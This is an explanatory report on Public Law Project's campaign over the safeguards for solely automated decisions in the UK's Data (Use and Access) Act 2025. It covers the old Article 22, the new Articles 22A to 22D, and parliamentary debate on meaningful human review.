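# Public Law Project and the safeguards for automated decisions in the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

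## What protected people from automated decisions before the Bill, and why was PLP involved?

Before the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, Article 22 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the country's main data protection law, restricted significant automated decisions about people in which no human took a real part. Section 80 of the Act replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026 and permit most of these decisions subject to safeguards. From 2021 onwards, Public Law Project (PLP), a legal charity concerned with how public bodies treat people, campaigned against loosening the restriction, first under a Conservative government and then under a Labour one.

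"Automated decision-making" (ADM) has a broad and a narrow sense. In its response to the consultation *Data: a new direction*, Public Law Project (2021) used the term for any decision process that a computer runs in whole or in part, whether the computer follows rules somebody wrote or patterns in past data. In *Automated decision-making and profiling* (2022), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, used it only for decisions with no human involvement. Article 22 covered only those decisions. Much of the argument is about cases in between, where a computer produces a score or grade and a person nominally decides.

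The A-level results of 2020 are the best-known British example. The pandemic had stopped that summer's exams, so Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used a statistical model to allocate grades. Public Law Project's written evidence to the Public Bill Committee (2025) notes that the model downgraded students from disadvantaged backgrounds. Ofqual argued that a computer had not decided the grades, because teachers had supplied some of the inputs. In its 2021 response, PLP took up the reply of three academics, Lilian Edwards, Rebecca Williams and Reuben Binns, that virtually every real system uses inputs that people produce, so on Ofqual's reading Article 22 would hardly apply to anything.

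### The old Article 22

The rule came from the EU's GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which gave people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it had legal or similarly significant effects on them. The UK kept the rule after leaving the EU, with small changes in wording that appear in *Automated individual decision making, including profiling*, the law firm Fieldfisher's copy of the UK text.

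The article applied only to decisions that were both solely automated and significant. The ICO treated a decision as solely automated unless a person reviewed the result before it took effect and had discretion to change it; a token review did not count. For example, a decision is solely automated if a factory's system sets each worker's pay from productivity data, but not if a clocking-in system flags a latecomer and an HR manager reviews the record before issuing a warning. The ICO's examples of significant decisions included an automatic refusal of online credit and an automated process for deciding whether someone is entitled to a benefit and how much to pay. Television recommendations were far too minor to count.

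Even when the article applied, three exceptions let an organisation make the decision. The organisation could obtain the person's explicit consent, and the ICO expected it to explain in the request that the decision would be entirely automated. It could show that the decision was necessary for a contract, as when a lender relies on a credit agency's score to decide on a loan. Or it could rely on a domestic law that required or authorised the decision and set out suitable safeguards.

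Legal authority was the natural exception for public bodies, and the ICO interpreted it broadly. A body might rely on an ordinary statutory or common law power, even if no statute mentioned automation, provided that automation was the most appropriate way to achieve its purpose and was reasonable in all the circumstances. Article 22 therefore allowed a department to automate benefit awards if it could justify doing so and followed the safeguards. For special category data, meaning sensitive data such as health, ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation, the organisation also needed explicit consent or a reason of substantial public interest.

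The safeguards depended on the exception. Under consent or contract, Article 22 itself guaranteed at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express a view, and a way to contest the decision. For decisions under legal authority, section 14 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) set out a procedure:

- The organisation had to tell the person in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that it had taken a solely automated decision.
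- The person had one month from receiving the notice to ask for a reconsideration, or for a new decision that was not solely automated.
- The organisation had to consider the request and any relevant information the person sent, comply with it, and report in writing what it had done and with what outcome. The ICO gave the time limit as one month, with up to two more for complex or multiple requests.

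Section 14 required people to be told that a decision was automated, but not why the computer had made it. Other articles of the UK GDPR entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but campaigners thought this too general to be much use. Marcus, Chaggar, Coldicutt and colleagues (2025) argued in the joint letter *Data Use and Access Bill*, which PLP also signed, that without a personalised explanation people could not tell whether a decision was fair, let alone prove in law that it was unfair.

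### How well it worked

Some evidence suggests that Article 22 discouraged departments from automating significant decisions. When PLP asked the prison and probation service about algorithms, an official replied that the service did not and would not use them to replace human decisions with a significant impact on staff, prisoners or people on probation. PLP inferred from this that at least some departments read the article broadly. The passage PLP quotes does not mention Article 22, but its wording closely follows the legal test.

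The clearest victories were won abroad, against private companies. Marcus and colleagues pointed out that a Dutch court had ruled against automated dismissals and pay-setting at the ride-hailing firms Uber and Ola, in a case that British claimants had brought. They also credited the old law with giving organisations that wanted to automate a strong incentive to ask early which exception they could use, and to record the answer.

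British courts had said little about what the article's key terms meant, and by 2024 PLP and the government agreed that it was unclear. PLP wanted Parliament to clarify the restriction so that it covered more decisions, while the government complained that the uncertainty was holding organisations back. At the Bill's second reading in the Lords, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister in charge, said that organisations did not know when they could automate decisions and sometimes resorted to "hollow attempts at token human involvement", according to Parallel Parliament's record of the *Data (Use and Access) Bill* debate.

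### Why a public law charity took up data protection

PLP is an independent national charity, about thirty years old when it answered the 2021 consultation, that works through casework, research and advocacy. According to JUSTICE and Public Law Project's *Briefing on Safe, Responsible and Transparent Automated Decision Making* (2024), it wants public bodies to decide fairly and lawfully, and people from any background to be able to challenge them when they do not. It turned to data protection law because it found little else to rely on. In its evidence to the Commons committee, it called the law on automated decisions "fragmented" and mostly developed by legislators and judges with human officials in mind. It wanted comprehensive reform. Until that came, it considered Article 22 imperfect but of "crucial importance", as one of the few safeguards that existed.

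The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, takes a similar view. Local Government Lawyer quotes it as saying that no specific legal framework governs the state's use of automated decision-making, and that judicial review, the usual way to challenge a public body in court, is not well suited to scrutinising these decisions.

Data protection law also produces documents that public lawyers need. The Ministry of Justice piloted a tool that proposed a security category for newly sentenced prisoners, which an officer could accept or reject. PLP used freedom of information law to obtain papers about it, and most of what it learned was in the ministry's data protection impact assessment, the written risk study required before high-risk processing. In the pilot, 10% of black, Asian and minority ethnic prisoners initially went into Category B, against 7% of white British prisoners.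 Article 22 might well not have applied to this tool, since an officer made the final decision, but without the assessment outsiders would have known far less about it.

Getting such papers was slow. PLP described replies that arrived months late and refusals on the ground that disclosure would help fraudsters. It also said that a successful request usually needs a lead, so the person asking must already suspect that a system exists.

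PLP created the Tracking Automated Government (TAG) register, a public database, to address that problem. PLP launched it on 9 February 2023 with 41 tools, and it listed 55 by October, according to Public Law Project's *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023). Users can search by public authority to see how a tool works, which factors it relies on and what PLP knows about its unequal effects. The register also flags a risk of discrimination, and cases where the authority has carried out no data protection or equality impact assessment. PLP built it for lawyers, journalists, researchers and people who suspect that an automated tool was used in their own case. Because the register includes tools that only inform an official's decision, a listing does not mean that Article 22 applied.

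### The campaign, 2021 to 2025

The 2021 consultation asked about a government taskforce's recommendation to remove Article 22 and allow solely automated decisions on any of the ordinary lawful grounds for processing data. PLP strongly disagreed, but it did want the article changed to cover decisions where officials merely rubber-stamp a computer's output, including out of automation bias, the well-documented tendency to trust computers too much. It also wanted the decision to open an investigation to count as "significant". Its examples were a Home Office tool that helped select couples for sham-marriage inquiries and a Department for Work and Pensions system that picked out benefit claims for fraud checks.

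PLP followed this in May 2022 with a briefing on the planned Data Reform Bill (Public Law Project, 2022). The resulting Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (DPDI Bill) kept a version of the restriction but reversed the default for most decisions. In its evidence on the second version of that Bill, PLP treated the change as a human rights matter and linked it to the ban on discrimination in Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights (Public Law Project, 2023). Citing that evidence, the Legal Action Group explained that a system's design or unrepresentative training data can build in bias, and that opacity then makes the discrimination hard to prove.

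When the DPDI Bill reached its Lords committee stage in March 2024, Selman and Leslie (2024), writing for PLP, warned that it would "flip" the presumption against solely automated decisions. PLP's joint briefing with JUSTICE, a law reform organisation, went well beyond Article 22, backing new clauses from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. One, modelled on the public sector equality duty, would have required public bodies to have "due regard" to using automated systems responsibly and minimising harm, with compulsory impact assessments. It would have covered partly automated decisions and data that identified nobody, neither of which Article 22 applied to. Another would have made the government's standard for publishing details of its algorithms legally binding.

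Ministers dropped the DPDI Bill before the July 2024 election, so none of this came to a conclusion. Labour's replacement, the Data (Use and Access) Bill, revived many of its provisions. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, said clause 80, which covered automated decisions, mimicked the Conservative version. The Lords dates below come from the Hansard table for the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025) and UK Parliament's *Lords tidies up Data Use and Access Bill* (2025). The Commons dates come from UK Parliament's second reading notice (2025) and Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025).

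| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 23 October 2024 | Introduction in the House of Lords |
| 19 November 2024 | Lords second reading |
| 3–18 December 2024 | Lords Grand Committee, four sittings |
| 21 and 28 January 2025 | Lords report stage |
| 5 February 2025 | Lords third reading |
| 12 February 2025 | Commons second reading |
| 4 March 2025 | Commons committee |
| 7 May 2025 | Commons report stage and third reading |
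| May–June 2025 | Exchanges between the two Houses |
| 19 June 2025 | Royal Assent |

Linkomies (2025) noted in *Data (Use and Access) Bill 2025 becomes law* that a dispute over AI training and copyright took up the last weeks of the Bill's passage.

PLP's first documented step on the new Bill was to sign a joint letter on 6 December 2024 to Peter Kyle, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, with Amnesty International UK, Privacy International and other groups and academics (Open Rights Group, 2024). The signatories asked him to re-examine the clauses so that machines alone would not make life-changing decisions. They gave the A-level grades as an example of a decision that people could challenge under the existing law but not under the Bill. Ofqual's position in 2020 suggests that such a challenge would have met more resistance than the signatories implied.

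PLP does not appear to have published its own briefing for the Lords stages. The closest record is the Big Brother Watch briefing, which lists PLP among nine organisations that supported a Lords amendment against clause 80. It does not show that PLP helped draft the amendment.

Its fullest statement came in early 2025, in the written evidence to the Commons committee. PLP made six recommendations:

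1. Apply the restriction in Article 22B to all significant decisions, whatever data they use.
2. Write the existing time limit and a requirement for personalised notice into Article 22C.
3. Guarantee, beyond the reach of regulations, that "meaningful" review means review by someone with the competence, training, authority and understanding of the data to change the decision.
4. Remove the minister's power in Article 22D(2) to settle by regulations which decisions count as significant.
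5. Place a statutory duty on public bodies to comply with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the government's form for publishing details of its tools.
6. Delete clauses 70(4) and 71(5), which let ministers alter other core data protection rules by regulations, as a Lords committee had advised.

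## What do Articles 22A to 22D allow, and why did PLP object?

The new articles let an organisation take almost any significant decision about a person by computer alone, as long as it uses no special category data and gives the person certain rights. The ICO described this as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026). PLP's first recommendation would have kept a prohibition for all significant decisions, and its second would have made the safeguards more specific.

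### The four articles

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* inserted Article 22A into the UK GDPR. Under this article, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The definition of a significant decision repeats the old law, but the test of meaningful human involvement had previously appeared only in guidance. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of characteristics such as a person's health, reliability or behaviour. The Act does not explain what makes involvement meaningful, and this omission was itself disputed.

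Article 22B contains what is left of the prohibition. An organisation may not take a solely automated significant decision that rests even partly on special category data, unless it meets one of two conditions:

- The person has given explicit consent to the processing of all the personal data behind the decision.
- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person, or the law requires or authorises it, and the processing is also necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

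These conditions are close to the old ones for special category data. The law firm Kennedys, in *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, said the new regime extends to partially automated processing of such data. That looks like a misreading, because the words "entirely or partly" in Article 22B(1) describe how far a decision is based on special category data, and the article still applies only to solely automated decisions.

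Whatever the data, Article 22B(4) also bars solely automated significant decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new lawful ground for purposes such as responding to emergencies, preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people. Freeths' *ICO publishes new guidance on recognised legitimate interests* explains that an organisation using this ground does not have to do the usual assessment weighing its own interests against the person's. In its draft guidance *How do we carry out ADM lawfully?* (2026), the ICO gives the example of a financial firm that automates fraud detection. The firm cannot use the new ground, but it may be able to use the older ground of "legitimate interests", which does require the assessment. The bar matters less to public bodies because, according to Freeths, they generally cannot use recognised legitimate interests for their statutory functions.

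Article 22C applies to every solely automated significant decision that uses personal data, sensitive or not. The organisation must have measures in place that:

- give the person information about such decisions;
- enable the person to make representations about them;
- enable the person to obtain human intervention;
- enable the person to contest them.

Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations in three areas, subject to the approval of both Houses of Parliament. The Secretary of State can decide whether human involvement is meaningful in particular cases, and whether a type of decision has a "similarly significant" effect. The third power covers the safeguards. The Secretary of State can add to them, specify how and when organisations must provide them, or declare certain measures insufficient, but cannot amend Article 22C.

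The police and other law enforcement bodies have a parallel set of rules, which covers only decisions with adverse effects. If the law authorises a decision based on sensitive data, they do not also have to show a substantial public interest. They can set aside the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The intelligence services have even looser rules, which apply only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. The rules therefore appear not to apply when someone has that opportunity but does not use it.

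The government brought the articles fully into force on 5 February 2026, with what the law firm Travers Smith called "minimal notice" in *UK's data protection reforms take effect* (2026). They do not apply retroactively (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, 2026). The ICO published draft guidance on 31 March and consulted on it until 29 May, but its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still called its guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming".

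### A benefit suspension under the old and new law

In its written evidence, Public Law Project (PLP) described a hypothetical case in which the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) automatically suspends someone's Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, because a computer predicted that the person might be a fraud risk. PLP used the case to criticise the minister's power over what counts as significant. The case is also useful for comparing the old and new rules, assuming that no official looks at it before the payments stop and that losing this income is a significant effect.

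The DWP, however, maintained in 2021 that it did not make automated decisions and used automation only to replace rules-based processing steps, according to JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021). Its model for detecting fraud in claims for Universal Credit advances gives each claimant a risk score and refers those above a threshold to staff, according to *Good decision making* in the barristers' magazine Counsel.

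Suppose first that the score uses no health data or other special category data. Under the old Article 22, the DWP needed one of the three exceptions. It had no contract with the claimant, and a claimant who depends on the department for money can hardly give free consent. That left the exception for decisions "required or authorised by domestic law" (*United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation*, 2016).

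Here the DWP had unusually explicit authority. Section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* allows a benefit decision to be made by an official or "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The section covers decisions under Part 1 of the Welfare Reform Act 2012, which created Universal Credit, and under the 1998 Act's chapter on benefit decisions. The DWP could therefore probably have automated the suspension before 2026 if that was reasonable, though it would have had to follow the section 14 procedure of written notice and reconsideration.

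Counsel reads section 2 more narrowly, as presuming that a human is responsible for the computer, so a fully automated process with little oversight might breach it. A claimant could still make that argument because the 2025 Act did not replace section 2.

Under the new law the DWP needs no exception, because Article 22B does not restrict the decision. It still needs an ordinary lawful basis for using the data, and the ICO expects public authorities to rely on "public task", which covers functions and powers laid down by law. In its draft guidance, the ICO tells authorities to check that they have no other reasonable, less intrusive way to achieve their purpose. The DWP must also provide the four safeguards in Article 22C.

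If the score also uses the claimant's health records, the decision falls under Article 22B. Even a small amount of special category data is enough, according to the ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026). Like the old law, the new one requires both legal authority and a substantial public interest. In fraud cases, the ICO expects the public interest condition to be the prevention or detection of unlawful acts, which the DWP could plausibly meet.

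| Data behind the suspension | Old law | New law |
|---|---|---|
| No special category data | Legal authority; written notice; one month to ask for reconsideration | Ordinary lawful basis; four safeguards, with no deadlines in Article 22C |
| Health data included | Legal authority and substantial public interest; same notice and deadline | Legal authority and substantial public interest; same four safeguards |

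The reform therefore changed little about what the government may automate in benefits. Other public bodies rarely need a statute as explicit as section 2, because the ICO interpreted "authorised by law" broadly before the reform and still does in its draft. Travers Smith described the old exception more narrowly, as covering decisions "specifically authorised by UK law", and an official who read it that way would have seen many more obstacles to automation. The prison service's reply to PLP suggested that the old default may also have discouraged automation that the exceptions allowed.

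Private companies gained more. The ICO gives the example of an employer that wants to automate the shortlisting of job applicants. The employer cannot rely on contract, because it will never employ most of the applicants, and consent is doubtful because they have so little bargaining power. Under the old rules it would have struggled to find an exception, but it can now rely on legitimate interests if it assesses the effect on applicants and supplies the safeguards.

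### PLP's objection to Article 22B

PLP argued that the restriction should depend on how a decision affects someone, not the type of data used. A person who loses their income because of a bad prediction is no better off if the computer used only addresses and payment records. PLP therefore proposed, in Recommendation 1, applying Article 22B to all significant decisions. Taken literally, this would have been stricter than the old law, because an online lender relying on contract would have had to show a substantial public interest even when it used no sensitive data. PLP offered no draft wording, and the rest of its evidence is about keeping the existing restriction.

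In its impact assessment, the government accepted that allowing most decisions to be fully automated created a risk of discrimination. According to Public Law Project (PLP), the government relied on the continued protection for special category data to reduce that risk. PLP said this protection would not reduce it, for two reasons.

One objection was that ordinary data can act as a proxy for sensitive data. If people of a particular ethnic origin are concentrated in certain areas, a model that scores people by postcode can disadvantage them without processing data about ethnicity. The other was that special category data does not include every characteristic that discrimination law protects. The list in Article 9 omits age and sex, for example.

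The DWP's analyses of its advances model illustrate the second reason. Counsel, citing Big Brother Watch's research, reports that the DWP found statistically significant disparities by age, reported illness, nationality and couple status. Of these, only reported illness is clearly special category data, so a rule based on Article 9 would largely miss such disparities. The model refers cases to staff, however, so the figures do not show what a fully automated system would do.

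The ICO's draft guidance deals with part of the proxy problem. If an organisation intends to infer someone's ethnicity or health, or to treat people differently because of such an inference, the ICO regards this as processing special category data, even if the inference is wrong. Because the test depends on intention, a model that disadvantages an ethnic group through its use of postcodes would still fall outside Article 22B if nobody intended that effect. The people affected could bring a discrimination claim under the Equality Act 2010, but they would first have to discover the pattern.

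### The A-level grades and SyRI

PLP gave two examples of algorithms that it says caused harm without using special category data. One was Ofqual's A-level model. The other was SyRI, a Dutch algorithm that drew on data such as water bills. PLP says SyRI led law enforcement officers to visit the homes of innocent migrants and accuse them of welfare fraud.

Both examples support the claim that ordinary data can do serious damage, but they are weaker evidence for restoring old Article 22. The article was in force in 2020 and did not prevent the A-level grades. Whether it applied to them depends partly on Ofqual's argument that teachers had supplied some of the inputs. The ICO's 2022 guidance weakens that argument, because under it a process may still be solely automated if a human enters the data and a computer then makes the decision. The guidance also treats the automated marking of multiple-choice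 exams as automated decision-making. It does not discuss the 2020 grades, but on its reasoning they look solely automated unless someone with the power to change each result reviewed it first. Their effect on university places would almost certainly have made them significant.

Even so, the exam authorities might have been able to rely on legal authority to use the model, and students would then have been entitled to a notice and a reconsideration. Under the new law, Article 22B would not apply if PLP is right about the data, but students would have the four safeguards. Neither version of the law is well designed for a fault in a model that affects a whole year group, because both leave each student to challenge their own result.

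It is less clear that Article 22B would have covered SyRI, even if it had extended to all types of data. PLP says officers visited people's homes, so a court might have found that they, rather than the algorithm, made the decision that mattered. It was also uncertain whether a decision to investigate someone counted as significant.

### PLP's objection to Article 22C

Baroness Jones, the minister, told the Lords that Article 22C would set out the existing safeguards "much more clearly". Public Law Project thought it was less clear in some respects. The old section 14, *Automated decision-making authorised by law* (2018), had at least specified how and when to notify people. Article 22C requires only "information about decisions" and does not specify when or in what form it must be given. PLP feared that an organisation might post a general statement in an obscure online privacy notice and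 leave people unaware that a computer had decided their case.

PLP also saw a gap in how decisions would be explained. It wanted public authorities, when communicating a decision, to tell people that they had used an automated tool and explain how and why they had reached the decision, including what the tool had contributed. Without this, PLP argued, people could not make useful representations or contest the result. In Recommendation 2, it asked Parliament to write the existing time limit and personalised notice into Article 22C.

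PLP also said that Article 22C added no new safeguards, which is a little harsh. The old Article 22's own safeguards for decisions based on consent or a contract did not include information about individual decisions, and section 14 did not expressly provide a right to contest a decision. Article 22C gives everyone the same four rights, including both of these.

The ICO has since interpreted the article much as PLP wanted. In its draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), it tells organisations to give information specific to the decision and not simply repeat the privacy notice. For example, someone refused a loan might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified. Organisations should explain how to challenge a decision when they issue it, and must respond to a challenge within the same time limits as before.

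This would meet most of recommendation 2 in practice. But it is draft guidance, and a court might decide that the short wording of Article 22C requires less. The Secretary of State could make the requirements binding under Article 22D(3), which allows regulations on how and when organisations must provide the safeguards.

### The case for the change

The government thought the old rules too complex. Travers Smith summarises its aims as removing unnecessary hurdles, encouraging innovation and efficiency, and keeping robust protection against unfairness and discrimination. Ministers were inconsistent about the size of the change. Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* notes that the government has called the result a "more permissive framework". In the Lords, however, Baroness Jones presented clause 80 as clarification and said it would help ensure that "people's futures are not being decided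 by an automated machine". Public Law Project (PLP) objected that the clause instead allowed such automated decisions where they did not use special category data. PLP was right about the text, since Article 22B permits those decisions.

techUK, a trade association with over 1,000 member organisations, supported the clause. Its *Briefing on Automated Decision Making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024) argued that the Bill would encourage automation in low-risk uses, such as personalised services and faster logins, while protecting people in high-risk ones such as mortgage and employment decisions. It also quoted the ICO's view that the clause "strikes a good balance" between the benefits of automation and protection for special category data.

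Much of techUK's evidence concerns systems that the old law barely affected. Article 22 never restricted faster logins, because they have no significant effect on anyone. The briefing also cites a US veterans' department that cut the time for sorting and digitising letters by 90%, but sorting letters is not a significant decision either. It also cites a DWP estimate that fraud models for Universal Credit could save about £1.6 billion by 2030–31. If those models refer cases to staff, as the advances model does, they do not need Article 22B.

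The better argument for reform is that some significant decisions are routine, and automating them can make them faster and more consistent. A lender or employer may have good reason to automate such decisions even if it cannot show that automation is necessary for a contract. techUK accepted that AI could amplify existing inequalities and called a right to human review of significant decisions essential. It therefore disagreed with PLP mainly about when a person should be involved. techUK was content with review after a complaint, whereas PLP wanted someone involved before the decision took effect.

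### Summers's alternative

In *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform*, published on 2 June 2025, shortly before the Bill became law, PLP research fellow Summers (2025) agreed with PLP's criticism of clause 80. He wrote that the new rule reflected neither the potential impact of decisions nor the limits of the technology. But he also argued against bringing back the old article, because he thought a rule requiring human involvement in only some decisions would become less suitable as public bodies automated more of their work.

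His reason was that human involvement is a matter of degree. An official may formally approve a decision without understanding the system or having time to check it, which does little to make the decision fair. Summers wanted the amount of involvement to depend on how much a decision calls for empathy, judgement or discretion. On that view, a simple calculation of entitlement might need very little involvement, while an assessment of whether someone has been dishonest might need a great deal.

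Summers proposed adapting administrative law, the rules that already govern officials' decisions. One of those rules forbids officials to act on irrelevant considerations. Summers asked how anyone could apply that rule to a machine-learning system that flags a benefit claim as fraudulent because of patterns no human can interpret. His article does not answer this question or include a draft law. The article is consistent with PLP's evidence, which defended Article 22 only as a stopgap, but it makes recommendation 1 look like a temporary way to limit the damage.

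## What happened to the attempts to guarantee real human review?

Peers tried at two stages in the Lords to write a standard of human review into clause 80, but the government rejected every version. It offered instead a code of practice, which the ICO would write after the Bill passed.

The amendments dealt with two kinds of review. The first happens before a decision takes effect, when an official looks at the computer's output. Under Article 22A, the decision counts as solely automated unless the official's involvement is "meaningful", and the only factor the Act names for judging this is how far the decision rests on profiling. The second happens afterwards, when the person affected uses the Article 22C right to human intervention. The Act sets no standard for this review.

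### Why "meaningful" is hard to pin down

Human involvement is a matter of degree, but the law draws a single line through it. Public Law Project (PLP) told the Commons committee that this had already led to litigation, and listed five doubtful cases. In each of them a person has formally made the decision, but that person:

- did not have the technical knowledge to understand what the system did;
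- had no authority to change the result;
- did not have enough time to review it properly;
- was swayed by automation bias;
- could not have understood the system anyway, because it was too opaque.

In two European cases, courts have ruled on how much human involvement is enough. In one, Uber drivers in the Netherlands challenged a system under which a machine identified apparent fraud and the company dismissed the drivers without appeal. People had played some part in the process, but Viscount Colville, a crossbench peer, quoted the court's finding that this part was "not … much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Grand Committee debates in the Lords on 16th Dec 2024* (2024). The court applied Article 22 because Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had.

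The other case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a score could count as a solely automated decision, even though a separate company decided on the loan. According to Public Law Project's summary of the judgment, this depended on how heavily the lender relied on the score in practice. A lender could therefore fail the test if its staff never overruled the score, even if they were well trained and had full authority to do so. The judgment came after Brexit, so it does not bind British courts, but they can take it into account.

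Lord Kamall, a Conservative, gave the committee an everyday example. An airport gate rejected his boarding pass, and for two hours four or five members of staff could not tell him why. They also seem to have been unable to change the result. The airline later explained that its system had raised a flag.

### The minimum standard that Baroness Jones had once proposed

PLP's third recommendation would have set a minimum standard for human review. A review would have counted as meaningful only if the reviewer had the necessary competence and training, the authority to alter the decision, and an "analytical understanding of the data". Ministers could still have made regulations about particular situations, but could not have lowered that standard.

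Baroness Jones had first tabled this wording as an amendment to the DPDI Bill, when Labour was in opposition. Lord Clement-Jones and Lord Knight, a Labour peer, tabled it again as amendment 110 (House of Lords, *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be moved in Grand Committee*, 2024). Jones was by then the minister and had to argue against it.

She replied that the Bill already dealt with the problem, because it defined solely automated decisions as those without meaningful human involvement, and ICO guidance required the involvement to be active. Clement-Jones asked whether regulations would define "meaningful human involvement" or the Bill already did. She said it was already in the Bill. The Bill contained the phrase but no criteria for applying it. Clement-Jones withdrew the amendment.

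Her colleague Lord Vallance gave a fuller reason at report stage on 21 January 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Report (1st Day) (Continued)*. He said the point at which human involvement becomes meaningful depends on the context, so the government had chosen not to be prescriptive. He also endorsed the ICO's existing position that someone with discretion to alter the decision must review it before it is applied.

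This argument is reasonable against a detailed definition but weaker against a minimum. It is hard to think of a context in which a review is meaningful if the reviewer cannot change the result, and Vallance himself treated the discretion to change it as essential. The requirement for "analytical understanding of the data" is easier to object to, because a benefits officer might judge a claim well from the file while knowing little about the data behind a risk score. Under the proposed wording, that decision would have counted as solely automated. The minimum also did not mention time, the third of PLP's doubtful cases, and it could not stop a qualified reviewer from deferring to the automated result.

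PLP itself pointed out a larger limit. Article 22B restricts only decisions that use special category data, so an official could still rubber-stamp any other decision, and the person affected would get only the Article 22C safeguards. Those safeguards include the right to contest the decision, so a good definition would still have been useful. But without PLP's first recommendation, the definition could not have guaranteed anyone a human decision in the first place.

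### "Solely" or "predominantly" automated

Amendment 114 would have extended the Article 22C safeguards from "solely" to "predominantly" automated decisions. Clement-Jones said it was in line with a more radical recommendation that the ICO had made in 2021. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher who supported it, wanted to stop organisations from avoiding their duties by adding trivial human steps. Jones answered that a predominantly automated decision already includes meaningful human involvement, so the person affected does not need the extra safeguards. When Clement-Jones tabled the same change at report stage as amendment 28, Vallance added that it would create uncertainty and might deter organisations from using beneficial systems.

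Viscount Camrose, who led for the Conservatives, defended the government's yes-or-no test. He argued that a decision either has meaningful human involvement or it does not, and that additional rights apply if it does not. He thought words such as "predominantly" or "mainly" would make the test less clear. The test has a practical advantage, because an organisation needs to know in advance whether it must notify people and offer them a review. But Camrose accepted that it depended heavily on the exact meaning of "meaningful human involvement". The test gives a clear result once someone has decided whether the human involvement was meaningful, which was the difficult question in the Uber and SCHUFA cases.

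Clement-Jones did not help his case by saying that a decision without meaningful human involvement could properly be called predominantly automated, because Article 22A already treats such a decision as solely automated. The change would have mattered for decisions in which a person makes a real but small contribution, for example by checking a few facts and otherwise following the computer's score. PLP did not ask for this change in its evidence. The Open Rights Group went further than Clement-Jones or PLP when delli Santi (2025), in *Briefing*, asked MPs to extend Article 22 rights to partly automated decisions.

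Amendment 113, proposed by Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, came closest to PLP's first recommendation. It would have applied the Article 22B restriction to decisions based on any personal data. Jones did not really answer it, but discussed it together with amendment 114 as if both were about predominantly automated decisions. Thomas did not move amendment 113, and nobody tabled an equivalent at report stage, although Clement-Jones proposed deleting clause 80.

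### Who should decide what counts

PLP wanted to limit ministers' power under Article 22D to define meaningful involvement. Its fourth recommendation was to remove their power to define which decisions are significant. Many decisions have several stages, and PLP feared that a minister could declare that a harmful interim step, such as the Universal Credit suspension in its example, was not significant.

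In the Law Gazette, Sinclair, a PLP research fellow, had objected more broadly to an earlier data bill. She argued that ministers might remove safeguards with virtually no parliamentary oversight, and that any such changes belonged in the bill itself. The objection has less force against the final Act, under which regulations can add to the safeguards but cannot amend Article 22C. It still applies to the definitions, because fewer people get the safeguards if a minister narrows the meaning of "solely automated".

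In committee, Camrose and Colville proposed removing the powers through amendments 114A and 115A, for nearly opposite reasons. Camrose feared "mission creep and micromanagement" and preferred to leave these judgements to organisations and the courts, with government guidance. Colville feared that a minister would decide that nominal human involvement was enough, which would deny British people the protection that the Uber drivers had won. Jones said the government needed the powers to keep up with technology. She pointed out that ministers would have to consult the Information Commissioner, act rationally and get approval from both Houses.

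Approval by both Houses is a weaker check than it sounds. Big Brother Watch, discussing another clause that uses the same procedure, said MPs last rejected regulations of this kind in 1978.

Clement-Jones and Knight proposed a different route in amendment 123, which would have given the Secretary of State six months after the Act passed to define meaningful involvement with the ICO or explain why no definition was needed. Jones first called this unnecessary because ministers could use their new power to describe meaningful involvement, then said that whether involvement was meaningful was best judged case by case with the help of ICO guidance. Knight asked how an organisation was supposed to do that, when it would have to hope that its judgement was right and might find out only when someone took action against it. Jones replied that the ICO would update its guidance after the Bill.

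At report stage, Clement-Jones retabled the six-month duty as amendment 36 and added amendment 29, which would have deleted the power over meaningful involvement. The lines listed for deletion in the House of Lords' *Marshalled List of Amendments to be moved on Report* (2025) appear to have also included the power over significant decisions. If so, amendment 29 would have achieved PLP's fourth recommendation and gone beyond its third. Camrose was now more supportive of a definition. He had proposed in December to remove all the powers in Article 22D, but in January he said he was more comfortable with the Bill's arrangements than Clement-Jones was. Vallance argued that the powers could strengthen protection, for example by setting a deadline for human intervention if organisations were too slow. Clement-Jones did not move either amendment.

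PLP had the same concern about two powers elsewhere in the Bill. Clause 70(4) lets ministers add to the list of recognised legitimate interests, and clause 71(5) lets them add exemptions from purpose limitation, the rule against reusing data for an incompatible purpose. PLP's sixth recommendation followed the advice of the Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which had called both powers inappropriate. PLP's evidence also quoted the government's Attorney General on the dangers of "excessive reliance on delegated powers".

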